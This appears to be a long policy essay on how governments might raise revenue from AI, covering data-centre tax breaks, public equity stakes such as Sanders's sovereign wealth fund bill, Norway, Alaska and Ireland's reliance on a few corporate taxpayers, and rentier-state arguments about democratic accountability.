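In June 2026 Virginia's legislature kept the exemption until 2035 and added a temporary tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity. The tax can raise at most $600 million a year for two years, about a third of what the exemption costs, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026).

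Most states exempt servers from sales tax, and Walczak (2025), in *State Taxation of Data Centers*, considers this consistent with the principle of not taxing business inputs. The conditions for the exemption are harder to defend. Texas requires an investment of at least $200 million, according to Fortune (2026), so a small firm that buys a few servers pays tax that a large data centre avoids. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio has proposed a federal tax of 100 percent on state and local incentives for large AI data centres, which would make them worthless.

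Local governments can also come to depend on data centres for revenue. Data centres supply 45 percent of Loudoun County's local taxes in its 2027 budget and 69 percent of the increase, according to Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget* (2026). If companies stopped replacing their servers, revenue would fall as the old ones lost value. The county has built up a reserve worth about 10 percent of its yearly data centre revenue, and now plans to slow its spending growth and use some of the extra money to borrow less.

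### Whether AI needs its own tax

Bunn and Muresianu, both at the Tax Foundation, argue that good tax policy means simple rules, low rates and broad bases, whatever the technology. The United States once relied on tariffs and taxes on particular goods because officials could collect them easily at ports and distilleries. Better technology later made it practical to tax income broadly, and they see a token tax as a step backwards. They expect existing taxes to raise revenue from AI as AI companies become profitable and their owners sell shares. To help displaced workers, they would repair unemployment insurance, which doesn't depend on the reason for a layoff.

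Muresianu adds that a special tax would slow AI adoption, as a tax on railways would have done in the nineteenth century. Irwin and colleagues would limit that risk by exempting smaller companies and waiting until AI profits became very large. But waiting would mean the tax raised nothing during the early years of job losses.

Ramzanali replies that the tax system already treats AI specially, through sales tax exemptions, property tax reductions and immediate deductions for equipment. He counts $75 billion of federal tax breaks in 2025 for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, although some of that tax is only postponed. He also wants taxes to do more than raise revenue, for example by making data centres pay for the costs they impose on their neighbours. That is a better argument for an electricity or water charge where the grid or reservoir is strained than for a national token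 tax.

Casar has a different reason for taxing AI use instead of profit. In an interview that TaxProf Blog quotes, he said a company's profits may have nothing to do with AI, while AI use would grow along with unemployment. But companies may also use more AI because it helps their staff produce more, and they would pay the same 3 percent tax.

The two sides partly agree. Bunn and Muresianu oppose tax breaks that only data centres receive, and Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute would abolish the industry's subsidies because he expects companies to build the data centres anyway. The main dispute is over expensing, which Ramzanali and Wyden count as a subsidy for AI. The Tax Foundation regards it as the correct treatment of any investment and would rather tax the resulting profits.

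## Public shares in AI companies

A government that owns shares in an AI company gains as soon as investors expect larger profits, while a government that taxes those profits has to wait until the company reports them somewhere it can tax them. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, President Trump and OpenAI all suggested some form of public ownership. Most of the plans would put the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund.

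### A tax on profit and a stake in the company

Suppose a state can either tax an AI company's profit at 21 percent or own 21 percent of its shares and charge no corporate tax. The company is worth $100 billion at the start, so the stake would cost $21 billion.

| Five years later | 21 percent profit tax | 21 percent stake |
|---|---|---|
| The company makes $10 billion of taxable profit a year and pays it all out | $2.1 billion a year | $2.1 billion a year in dividends |
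| The company is worth $300 billion but has no taxable profit | Nothing | Shares worth $63 billion, but no cash |
| The company fails | Nothing | Worthless shares, and a $21 billion loss if the state bought them |

The amounts in the first row match only because the company pays out all its profit. The company must pay its tax by a due date, but its directors decide whether to pay dividends, and a 21 percent shareholder usually can't force them to. If the state had both the tax and the stake, it would collect $2.1 billion in tax and 21 percent of the remaining $7.9 billion, or about $3.8 billion in all.

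A company could end up in the second row by deducting the cost of new chips every year, or by paying royalties to an affiliate in a low-tax country. Shareholders own the affiliate too, so the share price includes profit that the company books abroad. But to spend that value, the state has to sell shares or borrow against them.

Intel, the American chipmaker, shows how a government can gain from owning shares in a company when a profit tax would raise little. In August 2025 the US government took about 10 percent of Intel at $20.47 a share, in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded. Intel had lost $18.8 billion the year before, so a profit tax would have raised little. By the end of 2025 the shares traded at around $37, and the stake was worth about $16 billion. One company's share price over four months is weak evidence, and the price could have fallen just as far.

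### Buying shares

In October 2026 Canada's government announced a direct investment of up to $1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto AI developer valued at $36 billion, according to Trinh's *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (2026). That would buy at most about 4 percent of the company. The government had said in June that it would take stakes in promising AI firms to create "national champions", according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada to Provide Funding, Buy Equity Stakes in AI Startups* (2026). The United States has also taken a stake in IBM, according to Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026).

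A state that buys shares at the market price gives up as much value as it gets. It may expect to earn more on the shares than it pays in interest on its debt, but the difference compensates it for taking a risk, so buying shares does not, on average, replace lost tax.

A public stake can still work as insurance, because the shares would be worth most in the scenario that hurts the budget most. Suppose a government holds $100 billion of AI shares. If AI replaces much of the country's office workforce, the shares might triple in value just as revenue from taxes on pay falls. If AI disappoints, the shares might lose half their value, but people would keep their jobs and keep paying tax. Dynan and colleagues argue that policies that work in very different AI scenarios are especially valuable.

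### A levy paid in stock

The state can also get shares without paying for them. The legal scholars Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *Sharing the Algorithm*, propose a one-time tax that generative AI companies would pay in newly issued shares. At a 20 percent rate, a company with 100 shares would issue 25 more to the public, which would then own 25 of 125. Existing owners would keep all their shares, but each share would represent a smaller part of the company.

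The tax would apply to companies that have no profit, and to tax-exempt organisations. Unlike a wealth tax, it wouldn't require officials to value private companies, since they could collect a fifth of a company's shares without knowing what the company is worth. Bearer-Friend and Polcz leave the rate to politicians but rule out a controlling stake. They would therefore charge the tax only once, because a levy of 5 percent every year would give the state more than half of a company after 14 years.

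They suggest three forms the shares could take:

- The company issues the same classes of shares it already has. This is simple, but the public also gets part of any business unrelated to AI.
- The company moves its AI into a separate entity and hands over part of that. The public would then own only AI, but it might be the only outside shareholder, and the parent could drain value from the entity.
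- The law creates a new kind of share with fixed rights to votes, board seats or profits.

In June 2026, Sanders introduced a much larger version, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would give the public half of each company. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) say in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that the bill took up their framework.

| Subject | What the bill would do |
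|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations |
| Payment | New shares, until the Treasury holds 50 percent of each class |
| Later share issues | The company gives the fund one new share for every share it issues to investors or staff |
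| Other businesses | Companies must separate their AI business from the rest within 90 days |
| Control | Seven commissioners, whom the president appoints from lists supplied by congressional leaders, vote the shares and choose directors |
| Payout | Up to 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, for direct payments and public services |

Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and would at first pay about $1,000 a person each year, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The arithmetic is right, since a 5 percent payout would be $350 billion a year, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million Americans. That $350 billion would equal almost a fifth of federal payroll tax revenue.

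Finding the cash would be harder. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund couldn't sell its shares and that Sanders expects dividends to cover the payments, though he accepts that many AI firms are not yet profitable. To pay the fund $350 billion, the companies would have to pay all their shareholders $700 billion, roughly what the large American companies in the S&P 500 paid in 2025. If the AI companies paid dividends of 1 percent of their value, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 a person.

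Congress is unlikely to pass the bill before it lapses in January 2027.

### Voluntary pledges

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extreme profit. In its example schedule, a company gives away nothing on profit up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profit between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of profit between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that. With world output at about $120 trillion, a company that earned $100 billion would owe nothing, and one that earned $2 trillion would owe about $171 billion.

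The promise costs a company almost nothing today, so a company might sign to win public goodwill or head off a harsher tax. But because the promise is a claim on profit, a company could reduce what it owes by moving profit to an affiliate that hasn't signed. The promise also has to remain binding once the company is rich enough to fight or renegotiate it. OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and promised the rest to its nonprofit parent. In 2025, before any investor had reached the cap, the company replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit received about 26 percent of them.

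OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), presented as a set of early ideas, calls for a public wealth fund that gives every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens, according to passages quoted by Futurism. The paper leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out how to seed the fund. It also recommends higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings, according to The Decoder. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 percent of the company and had proposed that its rivals do the same, according to Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026).

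At the $850 billion valuation that Stan reports, 5 percent of OpenAI is worth $42.5 billion, or $125 for each American. A 5 percent annual payout on that stake would give each person about $6 a year. If every company in Sanders's estimate gave a 5 percent stake, the payout would be about $100 a person each year.

### Shares in people's own accounts

The investor Stanford objects in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches* that all these proposals leave the shares with the government. A government could instead put them in accounts that belong to individuals. In the United States, the Trump accounts created by the 2025 tax law are a model for this. They hold American shares, and the Treasury puts $1,000 in the account of each child born from 2025 to 2028. Roll Call reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested universal capital accounts as one way to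 support people who lose their work to AI.

Such accounts protect people's shares from a government that wants to spend them. They also bring the Treasury no new revenue except the tax on dividends and sales, so they would help the budget only by reducing how much support people need. Bearer-Friend and Polcz want the public to have influence over AI companies, and they add that the accounts would not provide it because scattered owners rarely vote.

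The accounts would also need limits on selling. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people who needed cash sold theirs cheaply, and a small group of buyers ended up with much of the country's industry.

### Norway and Alaska

Norway has the largest sovereign wealth fund, worth about 21 trillion kroner, or roughly $2 trillion, at the end of 2025. That is more than $350,000 per resident. The money came from oil and gas, through a 78 percent tax on profits, direct state stakes in the fields and dividends from a state-controlled oil company. Norway could demand so much because the fields were in its waters and companies couldn't move them.

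Norwegian governments aim to spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, which they estimated at 4 percent a year until 2017 and 3 percent since. They can spend more in a recession. Withdrawals now pay for about a quarter of the government's budget. The fund owns small stakes in thousands of companies and still lost 14 percent in 2022. A fund that held only AI companies would probably lose or gain more in a year, so a 5 percent payout looks high. At Norway's 3 percent, Sanders's fund would pay about $600 a person.

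Alaska has saved part of its oil revenue in a fund since 1976 and pays residents a yearly dividend. The Senate bill lists the recent payments as $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The fund was worth more in 2025 than in 2022, but the dividend fell because legislators decide each year how to split the withdrawal from the fund between residents and public services. The 2022 payment, made in an election year, was also higher because it included a one-off supplement for energy costs. The governor halved the dividend in 2016, when oil revenue collapsed, and Alaska's supreme court upheld the cut.

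Alaska limits withdrawals to 5 percent of the fund's average value over five earlier years, whereas the Senate bill would use the average for the current year. If a fund that had long been worth $7 trillion lost half its value and didn't recover, the Senate bill's rule would cut the maximum payout at once from $350 billion to $175 billion. A five-year rule would cut it by $35 billion a year for five years, but until the cuts ended, the maximum would be a larger share of the remaining fund.

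Norway's politicians have interfered with its sovereign wealth fund's choice of investments. In November 2025 parliament suspended the ethical rules on which companies the fund could own, partly because applying them might have forced it to sell its shares in large American technology companies. A fund that depended on a few such companies would find it even harder to act against them.

### Would investors still build?

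A levy on existing companies can't undo past investment. But the Senate bill would also apply to every company that later reached $200 million in AI receipts, so a start-up's founders would know that they would lose half the company if it grew that large. A company with $199 million in AI receipts would owe nothing, which would give it a strong reason to stop growing or to sell itself to a company that has already paid the levy.

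The rule on later share issues could do more damage. Suppose a company has paid the levy and wants to raise $1 billion to build a data centre. Private investors provide all the money, but the fund receives as many new shares as they do, so it owns half of what the company builds. The data centre has to be worth $2 billion before the private owners break even. Under the 50 percent cash-flow tax described earlier, the state would also pay half the cost, so the project would be worthwhile at any value above $1 billion. The bill would therefore push companies to fund growth with loans and retained profit.

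Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that their tax would reduce investment, but think enthusiasm for AI shares is probably strong enough to withstand it. Investors would also have to believe that the state would never repeat the tax. Doubt about this led Korinek and Lockwood to reject an open levy on wealth. Critics quoted in The Center Square expect AI companies to move abroad.

### Tax or confiscation

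The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, but not for taxes it collects. Courts have tended to treat a demand for money as a tax and a demand for a particular asset as a taking. Bearer-Friend and Polcz call this the most substantial hurdle for their plan. They argue that markets already treat listed shares much like cash. No court has ruled on the point, and their argument is weaker for shares in a private company.

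A levy paid in shares has some precedents. In 1929 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax that oyster packers paid in shells. In 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave a 23 percent stake in Clearview AI to people whose facial images the company had collected. Opponents could also call the levy a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. Congress couldn't sensibly do that with shares in a few dozen companies. The government would avoid both challenges if it bought the shares or received them as voluntary gifts.

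### A regulator that owns half the industry

The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* objects that a public stake would give everyone an interest in the profits of AI companies. If a new safety rule cut AI share prices by 10 percent, a government with a $7 trillion fund of AI shares would lose $700 billion on paper. Corporate tax already gives governments an interest in those profits, but ministers don't see the value of future tax revenue fall on the day they announce a rule.

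A company may also offer shares to win favours from the government. Reuters reported that OpenAI, which was preparing to list its shares, delayed the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request in the week before the 5 percent offer became public. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think small, equal stakes across the whole industry carry less risk of corruption than large stakes in chosen companies.

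Under Sanders's plan, the commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and the environment as well as solvency, and their directors could pursue those goals even if that reduced profit. Sanders says they could stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses. If they did, the government would keep more of its revenue from taxes on pay, but the shares that fund the $1,000 payments would be worth less.

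### Companies in other countries

The bill would treat some companies that moved abroad as American, for example if their former owners kept more than half the shares. It would not apply to a developer that started in Abu Dhabi or Beijing. Governments outside the United States have the same problem with OpenAI and Anthropic, because they can't make a foreign company issue shares to them.

Governments can buy shares in AI companies, as Norway's sovereign wealth fund does. A 1 percent stake in the companies that Sanders values at $14 trillion would cost $140 billion, and the buyer would receive 1 percent of their profits wherever they booked them. If Canadian banks replace staff with an American model, Canada's investment in Cohere earns nothing from it, because the profit goes to the American model's owners.

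## State capacity: what each source of revenue does to the state

Canada's stake in Cohere and its taxes on wages both bring in money, but the taxes also require employers across the country to report to the government throughout the year. State capacity, a government's ability to raise revenue and carry out its decisions, depends partly on that kind of routine contact.

### Why pay is easy to tax

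An American employer withholds income tax and the worker's share of payroll tax from each paycheck and sends them to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. The government gets the money before the worker can spend it, along with a record to check against the worker's tax return.

Employers and workers both have reasons to keep that record accurate. An employer that hides wages can't deduct them from its taxable profit, and a worker's pension depends on reported pay. A large firm that paid its staff off the books would also need hundreds of people to keep quiet. The IRS estimates that people fail to report about 1 percent of income when someone else withholds the tax, and 55 percent when there is little or no outside reporting, as with much self-employment income. Windfall Trust adds that wages carry few deductions and rarely move abroad.

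Pay is also a steady source of revenue. Between fiscal 2008 and 2009, the worst of the financial crisis, federal payroll tax receipts fell by 1 percent, while individual income tax receipts, which include tax on capital gains, fell by 20 percent and corporate tax receipts fell by 55 percent.

Automation would weaken this system even if total pay did not fall. A company with five employees and thousands of AI agents has fewer people who could report it for hiding money.

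The table compares pay with other sources of revenue. The ratings are rough and assume current law, except those for AI use and public shares, with which few governments have much experience.

| Source | Steadiness | Can the base move? | Ease of collection | Who hands over the money | Which countries can collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | High | Only if workers move | Easy, because employers withhold | Employers, for nearly every worker | Wherever people work |
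| Corporate profits | Low | Easily, on paper | Hard, because officials must check prices between affiliates | Mostly a few large companies | Wherever companies book profits |
| Capital gains | Very low, as in California | Owners can move or never sell | Easy after a sale of listed shares, hard before | A rich minority | Wherever shareholders live |
| Household consumption | Fairly high | Very little | Moderate, because sellers must register and keep invoices | Sellers, for everyone | Any country |
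| AI use | Unknown, because prices fall fast | Data centres can move, customers less so | Easy with an invoice, hard for free or self-run models | A few AI companies | Wherever customers are, if the United States doesn't retaliate |
| Public shares | Very low | No, since shares carry a claim on profit wherever it is booked | Easy once the state has the shares | A few companies | By levy, host countries; by purchase, any country with savings |

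### Ireland's ten companies

Ireland is a rich democracy that has come to rely on a few payers. Corporation tax supplied almost a third of its tax revenue in 2025, compared with an OECD average of about 12 percent in 2023. Ten companies paid 56 percent of the €32.9 billion in corporation tax, and another 84,581 paid the rest, according to *Corporation Tax* (2026), the annual analysis by Revenue, the Irish tax authority. The analysis excludes one-off money from a court case about Apple.

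The ten companies employed about 28,000 people in Ireland. These employees earned an average of €130,000 and paid more than €1 billion in income tax, far less than the €18.6 billion their employers paid in corporation tax.

In *More concentration, more risk*, Cronin (2026) estimates that three corporate groups paid 46 percent of Ireland's corporation tax in 2024. Two technology groups paid almost €11 billion between them. Cronin, an economist at the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the official budget watchdog, calls these estimates crude because tax records are confidential and the groups don't publish accounts for every Irish affiliate. If the two technology groups' payments halved, Ireland would lose about €5.5 billion. Income tax, which raised €36.6 billion in 2025 (Revenue, *Headline Results 2025*), would have to fall by 15 percent to cause the same loss.

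The ten companies that paid the most in 2022 paid 16 percent less the next year, but other companies more than made up the difference. Cronin thinks one of them was a drug maker that replaced another drug maker in the top three. The timing of payments can also upset a budget. Receipts reached €4.9 billion in September 2026, up from €1.8 billion a year earlier, because multinationals paid early, and the finance department then cut its near-term forecast (McNally 2026, *Corporation tax receipts jump to €4.9bn in September as multinationals pay early*).

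So far the risk has paid off. Receipts rose again to €10.8 billion in November, helped by the global minimum tax and strong technology earnings (The Irish Times, *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through*, 2026). Cronin names AI as one reason the future is so uncertain, because the biggest technology companies are investing heavily in it and may not earn the profits they hope for.

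Ireland set up two funds in 2024 to save some of this money. The Future Ireland Fund is for public spending from 2041 onwards. The Infrastructure, Climate and Nature Fund can support the budget in a downturn and pay for environmental projects. They held €12.7 billion and €4.1 billion respectively at the end of 2025, according to *Future Ireland Funds*, a report by the NTMA, the agency that manages both funds and the national debt. In July, NTMA (2026) expected them to hold about €17 billion and €6 billion by the end of 2026.

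The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Fiscal Assessment Report* (2026) calculates that without the corporation tax it considers excess, Ireland would have a deficit of more than €11 billion in 2026 and over €20 billion by 2030. The fund for downturns could therefore cover about half a year of the gap. The council also expects the government to borrow for some of its payments into the funds, because it is spending most of the tax that the funds were meant to save. In June the council said the government would spend €5 of every €6 it collected in corporation tax. By October, after the new budget, the share had risen to €6 of every €7, according to The Irish Times' *Budget puts public finances on worse trajectory, watchdog warns* (2026).

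Dependence may also affect how a government treats its largest taxpayers. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. The Irish government fought the order alongside the company and lost in 2024. It said it was defending its right to set its own tax rules, but it also had good reason to look reliable to the companies it depended on.

### Countries that only use AI

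Most countries can't copy Ireland, whose receipts depend on multinationals booking profits there. A country that buys AI from abroad can still tax what its own firms save by using it, which depends on the price of the AI.

Suppose firms in one country replace €5 billion a year of pay with imported AI. The government taxes pay at 35 percent and the workers find no other jobs, so it loses €1.75 billion a year. It taxes the firms' extra profit at 25 percent and charges a 10 percent levy on the AI companies' sales, and the levy doesn't change their prices.

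| Cost of the AI | Firms' saving | Corporate tax | Levy on AI sales | Share of lost tax recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €4 billion | €1 billion | €250 million | €400 million | 37 percent |
| €2 billion | €3 billion | €750 million | €200 million | 54 percent |
| €0.5 billion | €4.5 billion | €1,125 million | €50 million | 67 percent |

Cheap AI is therefore better for an importing country's budget than expensive AI, even though it leaves the levy with little to tax. If competition forces local firms to pass the saving on to customers, the government recovers money only when those customers spend the saving on things that local people make. The country's finance ministry has an interest in competition between AI suppliers and in being able to run open-weight models.

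Countries that export office work are worse off. When an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with AI, the bank keeps the saving. The Philippines loses the wages and the tax on them, and gets no AI sales or higher local profits to tax in return. Its call centres and other outsourcing firms employ well over a million people.

### Does taxation make governments answer to citizens?

Political scientists use the term rentier state for a government that lives mainly on income from oil or another resource. Many expect such a state to answer less to its citizens, and the same reasoning could apply to one that lived on AI:

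1. Rulers who need taxes from many people need their cooperation, because people can hide income, work less, leave or rebel.
2. To get it, rulers offer something in return, such as a say over taxes, courts that restrain officials, or better services.
3. Rulers with an oil field need only the few companies and workers who run it. They can use the money to buy support and pay the police.
4. AI income would also come from a few companies with few workers.
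5. A state that lived on AI income would therefore have less reason to listen to its citizens.

Field studies provide good evidence that taxation makes people demand more of their government. The economist Jonathan Weigel studied a Congolese city that sent property tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods. People in the taxed neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of nearly a third. Lucie Gadenne found that Brazilian towns improved school buildings when they collected more tax themselves, but not when they received larger grants.

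Evidence that governments give way is weaker. Saudi Arabia introduced a 5 percent VAT in 2018 and tripled it in 2020 without giving its citizens a vote. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that they tended to become more democratic when taxes rose relative to the services people received. Higher taxes relative to income had no such effect, which suggests people object to poor value more than to taxation itself.

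Using data from the same years, Ross also found that countries that exported more oil were less democratic. Oil may not be the cause, because oil states differ from others in many ways, and some were monarchies before anyone found oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil or minerals to make a country more authoritarian. In some of their tests, resource income was associated with more democracy.

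Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that studying the whole period together obscures a change. Until the 1970s, foreign oil companies kept much of the profit, so their host governments had little to spend on staying in power. When Andersen and Ross looked separately at the decades after governments had taken over the industry, oil did seem to help autocrats survive. If they are right, the curse occurs only when the state receives the income.

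The comparison with AI then depends on who collects the profit. A government that owned half of every AI company would look most like an oil state. If a government collected very little, the companies would keep the money, and citizens might have to worry more about corporate power than about a state that doesn't depend on their taxes.

A company can also move model weights to another country, but not an oil field. Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien argued in 1985 that rulers concede most to taxpayers who can move their property. A state that relied on a few mobile AI companies for revenue might still bargain, but mainly with those companies.

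Having many taxpayers does not guarantee citizens any influence either. Under a consumption tax that funds equal payments to everyone, as Korinek and Lockwood propose, people without jobs would pay the tax with money the government had given them, so threatening to stop paying would give them little influence. Premise 1 depends on citizens having something of their own to withhold.

### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

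*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Drago and Laine (2025), applies the rentier argument to AI that can do most jobs. Governments and companies pay for schools, health care and infrastructure partly because educated, healthy people produce more and pay more tax. If AI produced the income, that return would disappear and powerful people would have less reason to invest in everyone else. An earlier essay by Drago with the same title notes that resource-rich states often do worse than more diverse economies at raising ordinary people's living standards.

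*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues more broadly that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, officials and audiences. AI could replace people in each of these roles through small steps that look sensible at the time, without any AI system rebelling. As people lost these roles, the effects would reinforce one another. Companies that no longer needed workers could use their profits to influence laws, and governments that no longer needed taxpayers would have less reason to resist.

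Retired people are a difficult case for both arguments. In most rich countries they pay little tax on work and receive more from the state than they pay in, yet they do well in budgets because they vote. Elections give people influence even when they contribute nothing to the economy. Norway's experience supports this, since its parliament could dismiss governments by 1884, long before the country found its big oil fields in 1969. The counterargument is that pensioners have always been a minority whom working people were willing to support. No democracy has had a majority of voters in that position, and if one did, it might also have few officials and soldiers who could refuse unlawful orders.

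Several writers accept the comparison but disagree about the remedy. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes citizens' assemblies, whose members are picked by lot. These would give people a better way to express their views, but a government that didn't need its people could still ignore the result. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, recommends making AI available to everyone. That would preserve people's bargaining power as long as a person with an AI system can earn more than the system alone.

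In these arguments, the choice of tax matters less than whether citizens keep control of elections, courts and the police as the source of revenue changes. Ireland's politics remain competitive even though ten companies pay nearly a fifth of its tax. The evidence from oil is most worrying for countries whose institutions are already weak.

### How long it takes to build a tax

Losing or replacing a tax base can take a few years. Weinzierl points out that past economic upheavals led to major new taxes, including the modern income tax in the early twentieth century and VAT in the second half of the century, though governments were sometimes slow to respond.

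| Country | First official proposal or commitment | VAT or similar tax began | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1971 | 1973 | 2 |
| India | 2006 | 2017 | 11 |
| Japan | 1979 | 1989 | 10 |
| Australia | 1975 | 2000 | 25 |

Once politicians have agreed on a VAT, writing the law and registering businesses seems to take roughly two years. In the other three countries, the remaining time went mostly on politics. Expanding the tax after it starts can also take years. Japan began at 3 percent and took thirty years to reach 10. France adopted VAT in 1954 but did not extend it to shops until 1968.

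A crisis can speed up the building of a state's capacity to tax. During the Second World War the United States turned its income tax from a tax on the well-off into one that most workers paid. The number of people who owed it rose from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 40 million in 1945, and employers began withholding it in 1943. But the government relied on employers that already kept payrolls, and patriotism helped.

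Delaying a new tax is expensive because a government has to support displaced workers from the start. Suppose AI reduces revenue by 1 percent of GDP in the first year, 2 percent in the second and so on, and that support costs half as much as the lost revenue. A government that needs two years to introduce a new tax would borrow 4.5 percent of GDP in the meantime, before interest. One that needs four years would borrow 15 percent. Ieong and colleagues warn that countries that wait for proof of mass job losses may be left with inflation, capital controls, austerity or default.

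A government could reduce the delay by introducing a VAT at a low rate now and raising it if revenue from taxes on pay falls. The main objection is political. Opponents fear that governments will raise the rate whether or not AI takes jobs.

Taxes on pay are cheap to enforce because employers do most of the work, but taxes on profits and capital gains require specialists who can challenge a valuation. Such challenges are slow. For example, the US Tax Court did not rule on Facebook's 2010 transfer to Ireland until 2025. Despite this need for specialists, the IRS lost about a quarter of its staff in the first half of 2025. The economists William Boning, Nathaniel Hendren and colleagues estimate that each dollar the IRS spends auditing people in the top tenth by income brings in more than $12, most of it because they pay more tax in later years.

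AI could replace some of that labour. French officials used image-recognition software on aerial photographs of nine départements and found more than 20,000 undeclared swimming pools, worth about €10 million in tax. Newer systems can read contracts and compare a company's royalty payments with similar deals, work that now takes specialists months. But companies can use the same tools to design arrangements that are harder to challenge.

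Automated checks also spread mistakes faster. The Dutch tax authority used risk-scoring software to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and the software treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. Officials wrongly demanded repayments from tens of thousands of parents, some of whom lost their homes, and the government resigned over this in January 2021. A tax office that automates its checks still needs staff who can hear appeals and overrule the software.
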